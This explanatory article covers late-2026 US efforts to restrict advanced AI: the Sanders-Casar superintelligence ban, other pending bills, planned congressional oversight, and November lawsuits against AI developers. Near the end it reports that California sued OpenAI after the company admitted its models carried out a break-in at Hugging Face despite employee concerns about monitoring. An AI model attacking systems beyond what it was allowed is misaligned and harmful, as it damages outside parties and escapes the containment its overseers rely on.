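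The Sanders-Casar bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reports that people who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty." The United States would also have to seek international agreements against building superintelligence anywhere. This requirement addresses the objection that a ban would only hold back Americans, but the domestic pause would take effect whether or not other countries agreed.

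In their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Most researchers use the word for something far beyond the best humans. Current models already match skilled people at a good deal of programming and mathematics, so a strict regulator might decide that some of them qualify. Supporters of a halt may welcome that, but it would make the bill much broader than its name suggests.

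Some employees of AI companies support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind who said existential catastrophe was the "most likely outcome" of the present course. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. If it has not passed by early January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses, but they will have only 56 of the 60 Senate votes that most bills need, and Trump could veto any bill that passes.

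Other proposals are no closer to becoming law. The House's FRONTIER Act has been pending since July, and the draft that leaked from Anthropic in October was never introduced. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had earlier proposed a moratorium on data centers until Congress required government approval of AI systems and protected jobs and electricity customers. Representative Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom Public First supported, has a narrower bill on testing AI for nuclear risks. Members of both parties want the year-end defense bill to tighten controls on chip exports, mainly because they are concerned about sales to China.

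The new Democratic majority can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without Trump's signature. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts joked that technology executives would have to plant new forests to supply the paper for them. Democrats disagree about who should lead this oversight. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, has not ruled out a special House committee on AI, but Lau and colleagues note reports that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their own authority. Subpoenas could force companies to reveal how well they contain their models, but not to contain them better.

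### The November lawsuits

On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models, which Congress has not done. According to Claims Journal, the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and on the companies' own warnings. Four of the five companies were already facing the September lawsuit that accuses them of illegally agreeing to slow down.

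To grant the nonprofits' request, a judge would have to conclude that building a product can be an unfair business practice because of a catastrophe that has not happened, and then stop several of the country's most valuable companies from developing it. The court would also need evidence of how likely the catastrophe is, and experts disagree about that.

California's lawsuit is narrower and probably has a better chance. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) reports that the state sued on November 16 over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI has admitted that its models carried out the attack, and two employees reportedly raised concerns about monitoring beforehand. The case will test Jensen Huang's claim that existing liability law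 is enough. If California wins, every company that tests AI agents will have a financial reason to contain them properly, whatever its executives believe about extinction.
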